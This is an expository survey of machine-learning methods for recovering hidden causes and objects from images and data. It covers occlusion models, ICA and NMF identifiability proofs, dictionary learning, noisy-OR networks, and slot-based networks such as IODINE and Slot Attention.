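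Some images contain more than three objects, so no item on the list can explain them properly. With ten bars that each appear with probability 0.2, this happens in about 12% of images. When refitting, Henniges and colleagues excluded the images that seemed to have too many objects, and corrected the estimated frequency of the objects to compensate.

### How often the models find the bars

For the noiseless bars test with ten bars and 500 images, the published success rates are:

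| Model | Combination rule | Runs that found all ten bars |
|---|---|---|
| Saund | Noisy-OR | 27% |
| Dayan and Zemel | More competitive than noisy-OR | 69%, trained without overlapping bars |
| Lücke and Sahani, main version | Maximum | 81% |
| Lücke and Sahani, restricted version | Maximum | 96% |
| Lücke and colleagues | Occlusion | 86% |
| Henniges and colleagues | Occlusion | 78% |
| Principal and independent component analysis | Sum | 0% |

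Non-negative matrix factorization, which also adds its causes, can reach 100%, but only with sparsity constraints set by hand, according to Henniges and colleagues. This result shows that a model with the wrong combination rule can find the right parts, given suitable constraints. Their comparison includes no figure for sparse coding.

The occlusion models don't do better than the maximum here because all the bars are white, so the image doesn't show which bar is in front. The 2014 model also has to learn the noise level and the frequency of the bars, which were fixed in advance for the 2009 model. A version with coloured bars is a better test of occlusion. With eight bars on a 4 × 4 grid, the 2009 model found them all in 88% of runs and the 2014 model in 97%, although the 2014 model had twice as many images. When Lücke and colleagues raised the average number of bars per image from two to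 three, the success rate dropped to 26%. It didn't improve when they considered combinations of four bars instead of three, so they attributed the drop mainly to the search for good templates.

For that search, Henniges and colleagues used *annealing*, which flattens the posterior early in training to keep the model from settling on a solution too soon, and added random noise to the templates. Without these measures, the algorithm rarely found all the objects. Considering many more candidates and combinations also made success less likely, perhaps because the short list rules out poor solutions that explain each image with many objects. A more accurate posterior therefore doesn't always lead to better templates, although exact inference gave the best results in Frey and Jojic's comparison.

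The model's noise estimate can be used to choose between runs without knowing the true bars. A run that misses some bars usually needs a higher noise estimate to explain the images. Henniges and colleagues repeated training 20 times and kept the run with the lowest estimate. This procedure found all ten bars in all 50 trials. They warn that good and bad runs aren't always so easy to separate.

### Photographed objects and toy cars

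For more realistic shapes, both groups used COIL-100, a library of object photographs. Lücke and colleagues shrank six of the objects to 15 × 15 pixels, gave each a fixed place on a 25 × 25 background and generated 500 images with random depth orders. The model found all six objects in 84% of runs. With eight objects, it found all of them in 80% of runs.

Henniges and colleagues gave the model 30 templates and 8,000 images of 35 × 35 pixels, built from 20 objects. They painted each object in its average colour to match the model's assumptions. The model found all 20 objects in 44% of runs and usually missed only one in the others. Keeping the run with the least noise raised the rate to nearly 100%. The ten spare templates mostly contained noise or mixtures of several objects.

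Henniges and colleagues also took 500 photographs of up to five toy cars in three lanes, viewed from the side. A car could change lanes but always had the same horizontal position. After they subtracted the empty background, the model learned a mask for each car and estimated that a car was present with probability 0.17, compared with a true value of 0.2. But changing lanes moved a car slightly in the image, which blurred the masks. The yellow car was so similar to the background that its mask covered little more than its shadow. They didn't regard the method as ready for practical use.

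### Depth from familiar shapes

In these models each object has one fixed mask. Le Roux, Heess and colleagues (2011), in *Learning a Generative Model of Images by Factoring Appearance and Shape*, wanted a model that could generate many shapes and recognise a plausible one. They used *restricted Boltzmann machines* (RBMs), networks with one layer of visible units for the data and one of hidden units, and connections only between the layers. The probability of a state is

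log P(v, h) = vᵀWh + bᵀv + cᵀh − log Z,

where W, b and c are learned and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The hidden units are independent once the visible units are known, so inference takes a single pass, without the explaining away of a factorial model. The drawback of an RBM is that Z is a sum over all possible states, which is usually impossible to compute.

A single RBM tends to blur edges, because neighbouring pixels are almost always similar. The *masked RBM* instead has several layers in a random depth order, each with one RBM for its appearance and another for its shape. Each pixel shows the nearest layer whose shape covers it. In one comparison without the shape RBMs, four appearance RBMs of 128 hidden units each and a mask reconstructed 16 × 16 patches visibly better than one RBM of 1,024 units. Both representations used 1,024 bits, because the four RBMs have 512 hidden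 units in total and the mask takes another 512 bits to assign one of four layers to each of 256 pixels.

The shape RBM also provides evidence about depth. If a disc fits exactly into a round notch in a square, either the disc is in front of a complete square, or a notched square is in front of a shape that continues behind it. For each depth order, the algorithm uses the RBM to fill in the hidden part of each shape, then compares the probabilities of the completed shapes. If the RBM has learned that squares are common and notched squares are rare, the algorithm puts the disc in front. Because the layers compete for pixels, one-pass inference no longer works, so the algorithm uses Gibbs sampling.

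Le Roux and colleagues trained the shape model on 4,000 small images, each with a handwritten 3 and a circle, square or triangle, one in front of the other. No image showed a shape in isolation, but the model learned to generate complete shapes. It also inferred the correct order more than 95% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six possible orders of three layers. This is strong evidence that still images can reveal depth, although the images were already divided into labelled regions and the shapes were simple.

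On patches of natural images, the model generated sharp edges, and the depth orders it inferred looked plausible in simple cases. It tended to put small regions in front. It had difficulty with shading and often split a uniform patch into too many regions. Le Roux and colleagues covered larger images with overlapping 16 × 16 models, so that four of them competed for each pixel. In a photograph of a street, this separated many of the letters on signs from the background. But the model treated neighbouring patches as independent, so the images it generated looked like patchworks. Training it on natural images took about three weeks on one processor.

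### Training the whole model by gradient descent

*Efficient Inference in Occlusion-Aware Generative Models of Images* (Huang and Murphy, 2015) avoided this slow sampling with a *variational autoencoder*. Like the Helmholtz machine, a variational autoencoder pairs a generative network with a recognition network, but it trains both to improve the same bound on the likelihood. The recognition network outputs μ and σ, and the latent variable is z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The error then changes smoothly with μ and σ, so gradient descent can adjust them despite the random draw.

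Each layer has one set of variables for content and another for pose. The network generates an object in a standard position, moves it according to the pose, and combines the layers. Recognition works in the opposite direction:

1. Estimate the pose of the front object from the image.
2. Undo that pose, so that the object is in its standard position, and estimate its content.
3. Generate the object's layer L and subtract it from the image x, replacing negative values with zero: max(0, x − L).
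4. Repeat the process on what remains.

This resembles the greedy method of Williams and Titsias, but the pose comes from a network's prediction instead of a search through a list. In a test with single handwritten digits at random positions, the network learned to centre them within tens of training steps.

The main test used 100,000 training images of 50 × 50 pixels, each with two overlapping digits. The layered model achieved a better bound than a single-layer version or an ordinary variational autoencoder. Huang and Murphy also trained a classifier to name both digits from the latent variables. It was almost twice as accurate with the layered model's variables as with the ordinary autoencoder's. In the examples they show, the two layers often match the original digits, even when one digit hides much of the other.

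Huang and Murphy argue that a learned shape prior lets the model work out which object is in front without motion or labels. Their two-digit results are weaker evidence for this than the test with threes and simple shapes. Both digits are white, so the crossing of two strokes gives little information about which is on top. Huang and Murphy don't report how often the order was right, and the model could separate the digits well even with the wrong order. The subtraction step also suits black backgrounds, because zero can mean either that a pixel is black or that the front digit has already accounted for it.

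### Size, viewpoint and number

None of these models could divide a large photograph into whole objects. The toy-car images had 6,600 pixels, and the two-digit images had 2,500. The masked RBM could process a larger photograph, but it split any object bigger than 16 × 16 pixels into pieces. Huang and Murphy left real images to future work and thought that such images might require some labels.

Rotation in three dimensions was another problem. Both tests with COIL-100 used a single view of each object. An occlusive components model would need a separate template for each view, and it would treat the front and back of a mug as independent causes that could appear together. Huang and Murphy's pose variables can move or stretch a flat picture, but they can't show the other side of an object, so the content variables would have to represent each new view.

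Choosing how many objects to model also remained difficult. The occlusive models can infer how many objects are in an image, but the user has to choose the dictionary size. Le Roux and colleagues fixed the number of layers, as did Huang and Murphy, whose test images always contained two digits. Ross and Zemel suggested using reconstruction error to choose the number of quantizers, and on their shapes the error was 0.21 with the correct number, three, and 0.6 with six. The same problem arose in later attention-based networks for separating objects.

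## Proofs that hidden causes can be recovered, 1994 to 2020

Researchers judged the image models in the previous sections by looking at the learned templates or by counting the runs that found every bar. Over the same years, statisticians and computer scientists studied simpler models and proved when the data determine the causes uniquely and which algorithms are guaranteed to find them. Almost all of these proofs concern causes that combine by addition.

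### Independent sources and the Gaussian exception

The oldest results come from *independent component analysis* (ICA). Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, introduce it with two people talking in a room that contains two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances. More generally, n sources s produce n recordings

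x = As,

where A is an unknown invertible matrix of weights. The task is to recover both A and s from the recordings, assuming little more than that the sources are independent. Nobody can recover a source's scale, because doubling the source and halving its weights changes nothing. The same goes for its sign and for the order of the sources, so uniqueness here means uniqueness up to these harmless changes.

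Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined the method as a search for the linear transformation that makes its outputs as independent as possible. He gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. He also proved that the mixing matrix A is unique if at most one source is Gaussian.

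The reason for the exception becomes clear once the recordings are transformed so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. If the sources also have variance 1, only a rotation, possibly with a reflection, remains unknown. Correlations can't determine it, because uncorrelated variables with equal variances stay uncorrelated after any rotation. Principal components analysis uses only correlations, so it can't find the rotation.

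One statistic that can go further is the *kurtosis*, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. With two sources, looking at the data along a direction at angle θ gives y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, and independence implies that

kurt(y) = kurt(s₁) cos⁴θ + kurt(s₂) sin⁴θ.

| Sources | At 0° (source 1) | At 45° | At 90° (source 2) |
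|---|---|---|---|
| Two uniform | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| One uniform, one Gaussian | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Two Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two uniform sources, the kurtosis is furthest from zero along the directions of the sources. With one uniform and one Gaussian source, searching for the direction where kurtosis is furthest from zero finds only the uniform source, but the Gaussian source must then lie at right angles to it. With two Gaussian sources, the kurtosis is the same in every direction, and no other statistic would help, because of the same symmetry that prevents factor analysis from identifying its templates.

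Full independence is a strong assumption. Two people in an argument may raise their voices at the same moments, so a loud sound from one predicts a loud sound from the other, though it doesn't predict whether the other's sound wave is above or below zero. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) allows this kind of dependence by assuming only *pairwise mean independence*, which means that knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of any other. The paper proves that A is still unique for nearly all such sources, but generally not if even one source fails this condition with respect to one other.

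The qualification "nearly all" reflects a stricter condition than Comon's. Hyvärinen and Oja describe a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The pair is mean independent, because knowing one variable leaves the expected value of the other at 0. But the variables aren't independent, since one is 0 exactly when the other is not. Rotating the axes by 45° turns the four points into the four combinations of ±0.71 and ±0.71, which gives two independent variables. Both sets of axes satisfy mean independence, so that assumption can't distinguish them. One condition Ribot and colleagues use to exclude such cases is that all the sources have different kurtosis. In their simulations, enforcing full independence on sources that lacked it could make the estimates worse.

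### Parts that can only add

Independence is also the wrong assumption for a limb that can be in one of four positions. If each position has its own template, only one of the four templates can be active at a time. *Non-negative matrix factorization* instead assumes that neither the templates nor their activities can be negative, so each image is a sum of parts that cannot cancel one another.

Lee and Seung's *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* made the method popular in 1999. Friedrich's *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019) reproduces that paper's best-known comparison, in which three methods each learned 49 templates from 2,429 19 × 19 pixel images of faces. Vector quantization learned whole faces. Principal components analysis learned ghostly patterns that cover the whole face and combine by cancelling one another. Non-negative matrix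 factorization learned templates that resemble mouths, noses and other features, in several places and shapes.

This was again a judgement by eye. Friedrich also notes that Lee and Seung's update rule never increases the error but can get stuck before reaching even a local optimum. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time.

In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden asked when the factorization is unique. Forbidding negative numbers does not guarantee uniqueness. Suppose the data are two images of two pixels each, (1, 2) and (2, 1). The templates (1, 0) and (0, 1) can produce both images, but so can (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), and infinitely many other pairs. If the data also include the images (1, 0) and (0, 1), only the first pair works. In general, there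 are many solutions if every pixel is at least slightly bright in every image, so uniqueness depends on zeros in the data.

Their theorem covers sets of images that obey three rules:

- Each image is a sum of non-negative parts, and each part appears in one of several positions.
- Every position of every part has a pixel of its own, which no other template turns on.
- The set contains every combination of positions.

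The result depends largely on the last rule. Suppose a learned template contains both a raised left arm and a raised right arm. It cannot be used for images with only the left arm raised, because nothing can cancel its right arm. Those images need a template for the left arm alone, and once each arm has its own template, the combined one is unnecessary. If the two arms always rose together, the combined template would work as well as two separate ones. The greedy algorithm of Williams and Titsias had the same problem with two people who walked together.

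### The swimmer and its torso

To test the theorem, Donoho and Stodden drew a stick figure they called the swimmer. It has a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb can be in one of four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 images of 32 × 32 pixels. They ran Lee and Seung's published code on all 256. The code found the 16 limb positions correctly, but several of the templates also contained a faint copy of the torso.

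The torso breaks the rule about combinations because no image shows the limbs without it. Every image contains exactly one position of the left arm, so one could put the whole torso into each of the four left-arm templates, or a quarter of its brightness into each of the 16 limb templates. Both factorizations are exact because they give the torso the right brightness in every image. Ghahramani's horizontal and vertical lines have a similar ambiguity, although those templates can also take negative values.

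The formal rules allow a smaller version of this problem. If all four positions of an arm shared a shoulder pixel, each position could still have another pixel of its own, and the set could still contain every combination. But the shoulder pixel would be on in every image, and it could move to another limb's templates without changing any sum. So the rules need a further condition to guarantee the right parts, for instance that the positions of a limb share no pixels.

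### From uniqueness to an algorithm

Donoho and Stodden proved that the templates are identifiable under their three rules, but the code they tested was not guaranteed to find them. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) gave an algorithm with that guarantee in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. It requires only the second rule, that every template has a marker pixel that belongs to no other template. They call this rule *separability*.

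If someone pointed out the markers, the rest would be easy. The difficulty is finding them, since there are about 6 × 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 pixels from the swimmer's 1,024. The algorithm avoids this search as follows:

1. For each pixel, list its values across all the images and divide by their total, so that the list sums to 1. This list is the pixel's profile.
2. Use linear programming to check whether each profile is a weighted average of other, different profiles. Discard it if so.
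3. Treat the remaining profiles as the activities of the templates, and fit non-negative templates to them.

This works because only one template affects a marker pixel, so the pixel's profile has the same shape as that template's activity. The profile of any other pixel is a weighted average of the markers' profiles. Suppose two templates have the profiles (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) across three images. A pixel to which both contribute equally has the profile (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which is halfway between the other two, so the algorithm discards it.

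On the swimmer, each limb position appears in 64 images, so its markers equal 1/64 in those images and 0 elsewhere. The torso's pixels equal 1/256 everywhere, which is the average of the profiles of any one limb's four positions. The algorithm would therefore find the 16 limb positions but not the torso, and the last step would have to distribute the torso among the limbs. The result is a correct factorization with 16 templates, but other correct factorizations exist, so a guarantee that an algorithm finds a factorization doesn't imply that it finds the true parts.

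Arora and colleagues also prove that the method tolerates some noise. Let ε be the total error in a pixel's profile, and let α be the smallest distance between one template's profile and any weighted average of the others, where distance means the sum of absolute differences. The guarantee applies if

20ε/α + 13ε < α.

For the swimmer's limbs, α is 1.5, so ε can be almost 6% of the profile's total. If some parts tend to appear together, so that α is 0.1, ε has to be below 0.05%. The algorithm might still work with more noise, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

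Without separability, the problem is much harder. For r templates, n pixels and m images, Arora and colleagues give an exact algorithm whose running time grows as nm to the power r²2ʳ. This is polynomial if r is fixed, but with 16 templates the exponent is about 17 million. They also show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, any exact algorithm needs an exponent that grows at least in proportion to r.

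Whether markers exist depends on the data. *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2013) gives three kinds of data in which people assume they do. In a collection of documents, a marker is a word that appears in only one topic. In satellite images taken at many wavelengths, it is a pixel that contains only one material, and in sound recordings it is a moment when only one source is active. The assumption is plausible for documents because a collection usually has thousands of words and only dozens of topics.

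### Causes that are rarely active

Templates for natural images contain both positive and negative values, and so do the directions that researchers look for in neural networks. For such data, the useful assumption is that each cause is active in only a few samples. *Dictionary learning* writes the data as

Y = AX,

where each column of Y is a sample, the columns of A are the templates and X contains their activities, most of which are zero. This is the sparse coding model of Olshausen and Field without noise, and several theorems on sparse autoencoders start from it.

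Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, consider the case where A is square and invertible, with n templates for n-dimensional data. They assume that the activities are random and sparse, and prove that on the order of n log n samples are enough to determine the activities uniquely. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers both A and X with high probability if X is sparse enough.

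They start from the fact that, since A is invertible, the combinations of the rows of Y are exactly those of the rows of X. Each row of X lists one cause's activity in every sample. If each cause is active in 10% of samples, a combination of two rows is usually nonzero in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of them. So the rows of X are the sparsest combinations, and one can look for them among the combinations of Y's rows without knowing A.

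Searching directly for the sparsest combination would take far too long, so the algorithm minimises the sum of absolute values instead. It also needs a constraint, because otherwise the best combination would be zero everywhere. The algorithm adds two samples to get a vector r and requires the combination's weights w to satisfy w · r = 1. *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) describes the proof's main insight, which is to rewrite this problem in terms of the unknown rows of X. The constraint then involves only the causes active in the two samples.

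Suppose those are causes 1 and 2, their combined activities are 2 and 1, and the absolute values in each row of X add up to 100. The weights z₁ and z₂ on the two rows must satisfy 2z₁ + z₂ = 1.

| Weight on row 1 | Weight on row 2 | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | about 75 |

Row 1 alone minimizes the objective, so the algorithm has isolated a single cause. The last figure is approximate because the two rows partly cancel in samples where both causes are active with opposite signs. Such cancellation is rare if the causes are sparse, but with dense causes it can give a mixture a lower objective value than any single row. The algorithm repeats the calculation with other pairs of samples and keeps the sparsest results.

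*A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) shows that the algorithm finds none of the rows of X if each cause is active with a probability above some constant times √(log n / n). If the constant were 1, this limit would be about 3% for n = 10,000, or 300 active causes per sample. The original proof that the algorithm works required a number of samples proportional to n² log² n, but a modified version of the algorithm needs a number proportional to only n log n. Ignoring constants, that is about 7,000 samples instead of 48 million for n = 1,000.

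### More templates than dimensions

A square dictionary is often too small, because there can be more possible causes than pixels. When there are, A has no inverse, and the rows of X are no longer combinations of the rows of Y. Arora, Ge and Moitra gave a polynomial-time algorithm for such *overcomplete* dictionaries in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013). It requires any two templates to be nearly perpendicular. A dictionary of length-1 templates is *μ-incoherent* if the inner product of any two templates is at most μ/√n in absolute value. With 10,000 pixels and μ = 1, the limit is 0.01.

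Incoherence also limits how many causes can be active together. Suppose k causes are active with strength 1, and someone tries to identify them by taking the inner product of the sample with each template. For an active template the result is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ/√n, because the other active templates can each subtract up to μ/√n. For an inactive one it is at most kμ/√n. The two can't be confused if

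k < ½(1 + √n/μ),

which allows 50 active causes in the example. This calculation assumes that the templates are already known. Arora, Ge and Moitra's algorithm has to learn them as well, yet the number of active causes it allows is close to what the best methods can handle with a known dictionary. It also tolerates substantial Gaussian noise, and the extra time and data it needs for higher accuracy grow only with the logarithm of the accuracy. The guarantee assumes random activities as well as incoherent templates.

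### Noisy-OR becomes a sum

All the models so far in this section are sums. Noisy-OR is the main model of interacting causes about which researchers proved results in this period, and the proofs depend on turning it into a sum.

Let fᵢⱼ be the probability that cause j, if present, fails to turn on pixel i. With hⱼ = 1 for a cause that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the noisy-OR rule gives

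P(xᵢ = 0 | h) = fᵢ₁^h₁ × fᵢ₂^h₂ × … × fᵢ_d^h_d,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are exponents. Taking logarithms gives

log P(xᵢ = 0 | h) = h₁ log fᵢ₁ + h₂ log fᵢ₂ + … + h_d log fᵢ_d.

The log probability that the pixel is off is therefore linear in the causes. For two causes of strength 0.6 and 0.7, it is log 0.4 + log 0.3 = log 0.12 ≈ −2.12.

Nobody can observe this quantity, since the causes are hidden. What one can observe is how often pixels are off over all images. If the causes are independent, each contributes its own factor to the probability that two pixels are both off, so the logarithm is still a sum with one term per cause. Consider

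M₁₂ = log [P(x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0) / (P(x₁ = 0) P(x₂ = 0))],

the *pointwise mutual information* of two pixels being off. If each cause is present with a small probability ρ, cause j contributes approximately

ρ(1 − f₁ⱼ)(1 − f₂ⱼ).

For example, if a cause is present with probability 0.1 and turns on the first pixel with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.7, the approximation gives 0.042. The exact value is log(0.912/(0.94 × 0.93)) = 0.0423.

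### Learning diseases from symptoms

In *Unsupervised Learning of Noisy-Or Bayesian Networks* (2013), Halpern and Sontag gave a polynomial-time algorithm that provably learns a large family of noisy-OR networks, though not all of them. Their example was medical diagnosis. In a network called QMR-DT, the hidden causes are diseases and the observations are symptoms and test results. They expected the algorithm to be most useful where experts already know which diseases can cause which symptoms.

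The additive terms explain why that knowledge helps. Suppose three symptoms have exactly one disease in common. The pairwise values M₁₂, M₁₃ and M₂₃, together with a similar three-way value M₁₂₃, are four numbers, and there are four unknowns: how common the disease is and how strongly it causes each symptom. If the strengths are s₁, s₂ and s₃, then M₁₂ ≈ ρs₁s₂ and M₁₂₃ ≈ ρs₁s₂s₃ (with a suitable choice of sign), so

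s₃ ≈ M₁₂₃ / M₁₂ and ρ ≈ M₁₂M₁₃M₂₃ / M₁₂₃².

With values of 0.042, 0.030 and 0.035 for the pairs and 0.021 for the triple, this gives a strength of 0.5 for the third symptom and a frequency of 0.1 for the disease. Subtracting the disease's terms from the values for other symptoms may then leave another group of three with only one unexplained disease in common. The procedure does not require inferring which diseases any patient has. However, it cannot start if every group of three symptoms shares several diseases.

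Arora, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Provable learning of Noisy-or Networks*, instead use *tensor decomposition*, which analyses all the groups of three together. The pairwise values form a matrix that is approximately a sum of simple patterns, one per cause. Rotating the patterns leaves this matrix unchanged, so it doesn't determine them, just as correlations don't determine the sources in ICA. The three-way values form a cube of numbers, and a cube that is a sum of such patterns can be split into them in only one way if the patterns are linearly independent.

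The remaining difficulty is that the values are only approximately sums of these patterns. Unlike sampling noise, this error does not shrink as the number of samples grows, and it is correlated with the signal, so Arora and colleagues had to rework every step of the usual analysis. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) explains that the method recovers the causes' patterns approximately because the terms the approximation leaves out are much smaller than those it keeps.

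How much smaller depends on how common the causes are. In the bars test, a line that is present always turns on its pixels, and its exact contribution to the value for two of those pixels is −log(1 − ρ). The approximation gives 0.125 instead of 0.134 for Földiák's images, where ρ is 1/8, but only 0.625 instead of 0.98 for Saund's denser images, where ρ is 0.625. So a method based on this approximation suits rare causes. Saund's algorithm found all 16 lines in the dense images, though it had no guarantee of finding them.

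### Fitting more causes than exist

Many of these proofs assume that the number of causes is known. In *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models* (2019), Buhai and colleagues studied what happens when a model has too many. They generated seven data sets for noisy-OR networks, several with 8 true causes and 64 observed variables. In one set, each cause was a small picture on an 8 × 8 grid. In others, each cause affected 8 or 24 randomly chosen variables. Two more sets tested what happens when the model is wrong, either because the data don't come from a noisy-OR network or because they include extra causes that occur very rarely.

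They trained models with different numbers of causes and found that training recovered the true causes more readily when the model had more than the true number. Frey and Jojic's library of pictures also had spares, as did the dictionary of Henniges and colleagues. A spare gives the search another chance to find a cause it would otherwise miss, but this does not show that the solution is unique. In all three studies the researchers knew the true causes, so they could tell which learned ones were superfluous. With real data, someone has to decide which to discard without knowing the true causes.

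### Opaque objects that move

Occlusion breaks the assumption that causes add, because an object's contribution to the image depends on what is in front of it. The swimmer avoids this problem because its parts don't overlap, so a sum, a maximum and occlusion all produce the same image. Taking logarithms, as in noisy-OR, doesn't help, because another cause in a noisy-OR network can only make a pixel more likely to be on. A black object in front of a white one turns pixels off, and the same object behind the white one has no effect.

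Movement breaks most of the other assumptions, even for objects that never overlap. The proofs require a fixed template for each cause, so an object that moves needs a separate template for every position. Take a bright square of 10 × 10 pixels that can be anywhere in an image of 100 × 100:

- The square has 91² = 8,281 positions. Two objects of this size need 16,562 templates for 10,000 pixels, which is too many for ICA or for Spielman, Wang and Wright's theorem.
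- Away from the edges of the image, each pixel belongs to 100 different positions of the square, so these positions have no marker pixels.
- Two positions that differ by one pixel share 90 of their 100 pixels, and their templates have an inner product of 0.9. With that much overlap, the bound on k above allows only one active template per image.
- The square can be in only one place at a time, so the activities of its templates are not independent, as ICA and the noisy-OR proofs require.

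Frey and Jojic's position variable makes the extra templates unnecessary. But moving an object isn't the same as making a fixed template stronger or weaker, so the image in their model is no longer a linear function of the causes, and none of these theorems applies.

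## Neural networks that separate objects, 2016 to 2026

Jojic and Frey derived a separate update formula for each latent cause in a flexible sprite, so changing the model meant deriving new formulas. Amortised inference avoids this, because the inference network learns by gradient descent along with the generative model, as in Huang and Murphy's layered autoencoder.

Explaining away is still a problem, because a network that outputs every object independently in one pass can easily describe the same object twice. Three influential designs handle this in different parts of the network.

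### One object after another

Eslami, Heess and colleagues (2016), in *Attend, Infer, Repeat*, introduced a model known as AIR. To generate an image, AIR draws a number of objects and gives each one a code for its appearance and three numbers for its position and scale. A decoder network turns each code into a small picture, and the model adds the pictures together. Inference finds one object per step:

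1. Combine the image with a memory of the objects found so far, and output the probability that there is another object. Draw yes or no, and stop if the answer is no.
2. Output the object's position and scale, and cut out that part of the image.
3. Encode the cut-out as an appearance code.
4. Update the memory and repeat.

The memory allows explaining away because it makes the description of each object depend on the earlier ones. For the pixel with two possible causes, a posterior built this way can be exact, unlike a mean-field posterior. The first cause is present with probability 0.53. The second is present with probability 0.1 if the first is present, and with probability 1 if the first is absent.

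Eslami and colleagues trained AIR on 60,000 images, each with zero, one or two handwritten digits that didn't overlap. AIR learned to count and locate the digits without labels. It could take up to three steps per image, but it learned never to use the third. It learned a different order for visiting the digits in each training run.

However, a network trained on up to two digits couldn't count three, and Eslami and colleagues think its learned memory was the cause, because it had learned that a third never appears. They also tried replacing the image at each step with the difference between the image and the reconstruction so far, and this variant handled three digits well. Subtraction suits AIR because AIR forms an image by adding its objects together. Even in a test with overlapping coloured shapes, no shape hid another.

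Another experiment used a predefined 3D renderer and models of cups, pans and plates, so the network only had to infer which items were on a table and where. It was mostly accurate on rendered scenes, but transfer to real photographs remained difficult. Inference took about 8 milliseconds per image. Fitting each scene by gradient descent took tens or hundreds of steps, at 5 milliseconds per step for each object. In a simpler test with one object, gradient descent was also less stable and more likely to get stuck in a local minimum.

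### Refining every object together

Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, presented IODINE, which infers all the objects in parallel. IODINE has a fixed number of *slots*, groups of latent variables that are each meant to describe one object. A shared decoder turns slot k into an appearance μ and a mask m, and the masks sum to 1 at every pixel. The probability of pixel i is

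p(xᵢ | z) = Σₖ mᵢₖ N(xᵢ; μᵢₖ, σ²).

Williams and Titsias used the same kind of mixture for an object and its background. The mixture has no depth order, although a slot's appearance can continue behind whatever hides it.

IODINE starts with a rough guess for every slot and improves it over several rounds:

1. Draw a value for each slot from its current approximate posterior.
2. Decode the slots and compare the result with the image.
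3. For each slot, give a refinement network the image, the slot's appearance and mask, and the gradients of the likelihood bound.
4. Add the network's output to the parameters of that slot's posterior, and repeat.

The network refines each slot separately, so the slots influence one another only through these inputs. The gradients show what the other slots have yet to explain. For the appearance of slot k at pixel i, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

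rᵢₖ (xᵢ − μᵢₖ) / σ²,

where rᵢₖ is the probability that the pixel belongs to that slot. Suppose the pixel is 0.9, σ is 0.1 and a slot predicts 0.5. If no other slot is available, the gradient is 40. If a second slot with an equal mask value predicts 0.9 exactly, the first slot's share of the pixel falls to about 0.0003 and its gradient to 0.013. It then has almost no reason to change its prediction there. In an example that Greff and colleagues show, two slots both start on the same large cylinder and end up on different objects.

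They also removed the refinement network's inputs one at a time. Most removals made no noticeable difference, perhaps because the inputs contain overlapping information. The exception was the gradient for the posterior's parameters, which often improved the results substantially when included.

IODINE draws random samples in each round, so it can decompose an ambiguous image in different ways. Given an arrangement of Tetris pieces with three valid decompositions, it found different ones on different attempts, and sometimes an invalid one.

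The number of slots matters most during training. After training with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, IODINE could separate nine objects when given 11 slots. But when Greff and colleagues trained it on the same scenes with three or five slots, it learned to put several objects in each slot, and adding slots later didn't correct this.

### Competing for image features

IODINE has to decode the whole image in every round. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, moved the competition to an earlier stage. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small area. The slots start as random draws from one Gaussian distribution and go through three rounds of updates:

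1. Compute a similarity Mᵢⱼ between every feature i and every slot j, using learned projections of both.
2. Divide each feature among the slots with a softmax, aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
3. For each slot, average the projected features, weighted by its shares.
4. Use that average to update the slot, with a small recurrent network that all slots share.

The softmax in the second step produces the explaining away. Suppose a feature has similarities of 2, 0 and 0 to three slots. The first slot gets 79% of the feature. If the second slot's similarity rises to 4, the first slot's share drops to 12%, although its own similarity hasn't changed. Attention more commonly applies the softmax over the features, separately for each slot, so two slots could concentrate on the same object without affecting each other.

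Locatello and colleagues compare the procedure to soft k-means clustering, with slots as the cluster centres. The slots need random starting values because two identical slots would receive identical shares and stay identical. Since all slots share the same update network, any slot can represent any object, whereas each of Ghahramani's quantizers specialised in one shape.

Slot Attention decodes the slots only once, after the last round, so unlike IODINE it can't use errors in the reconstruction to correct them. It also has no posterior over the contents of a slot. But training on one data set took about a day on eight processors, compared with a week for IODINE.

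Researchers usually scored these models with the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how well the predicted groups of pixels match the true objects. Zero is chance and 100 is perfect, and the scores below leave out the background. CLEVR6 contains rendered scenes with up to six plain cubes, spheres and cylinders. The other two sets contain flat coloured shapes and Tetris-like pieces:

| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
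|---|---|---|---|
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |

Locatello and colleagues excluded one of five Slot Attention runs from the last score because it divided the images into stripes. They note that the run could be identified by its high reconstruction error.

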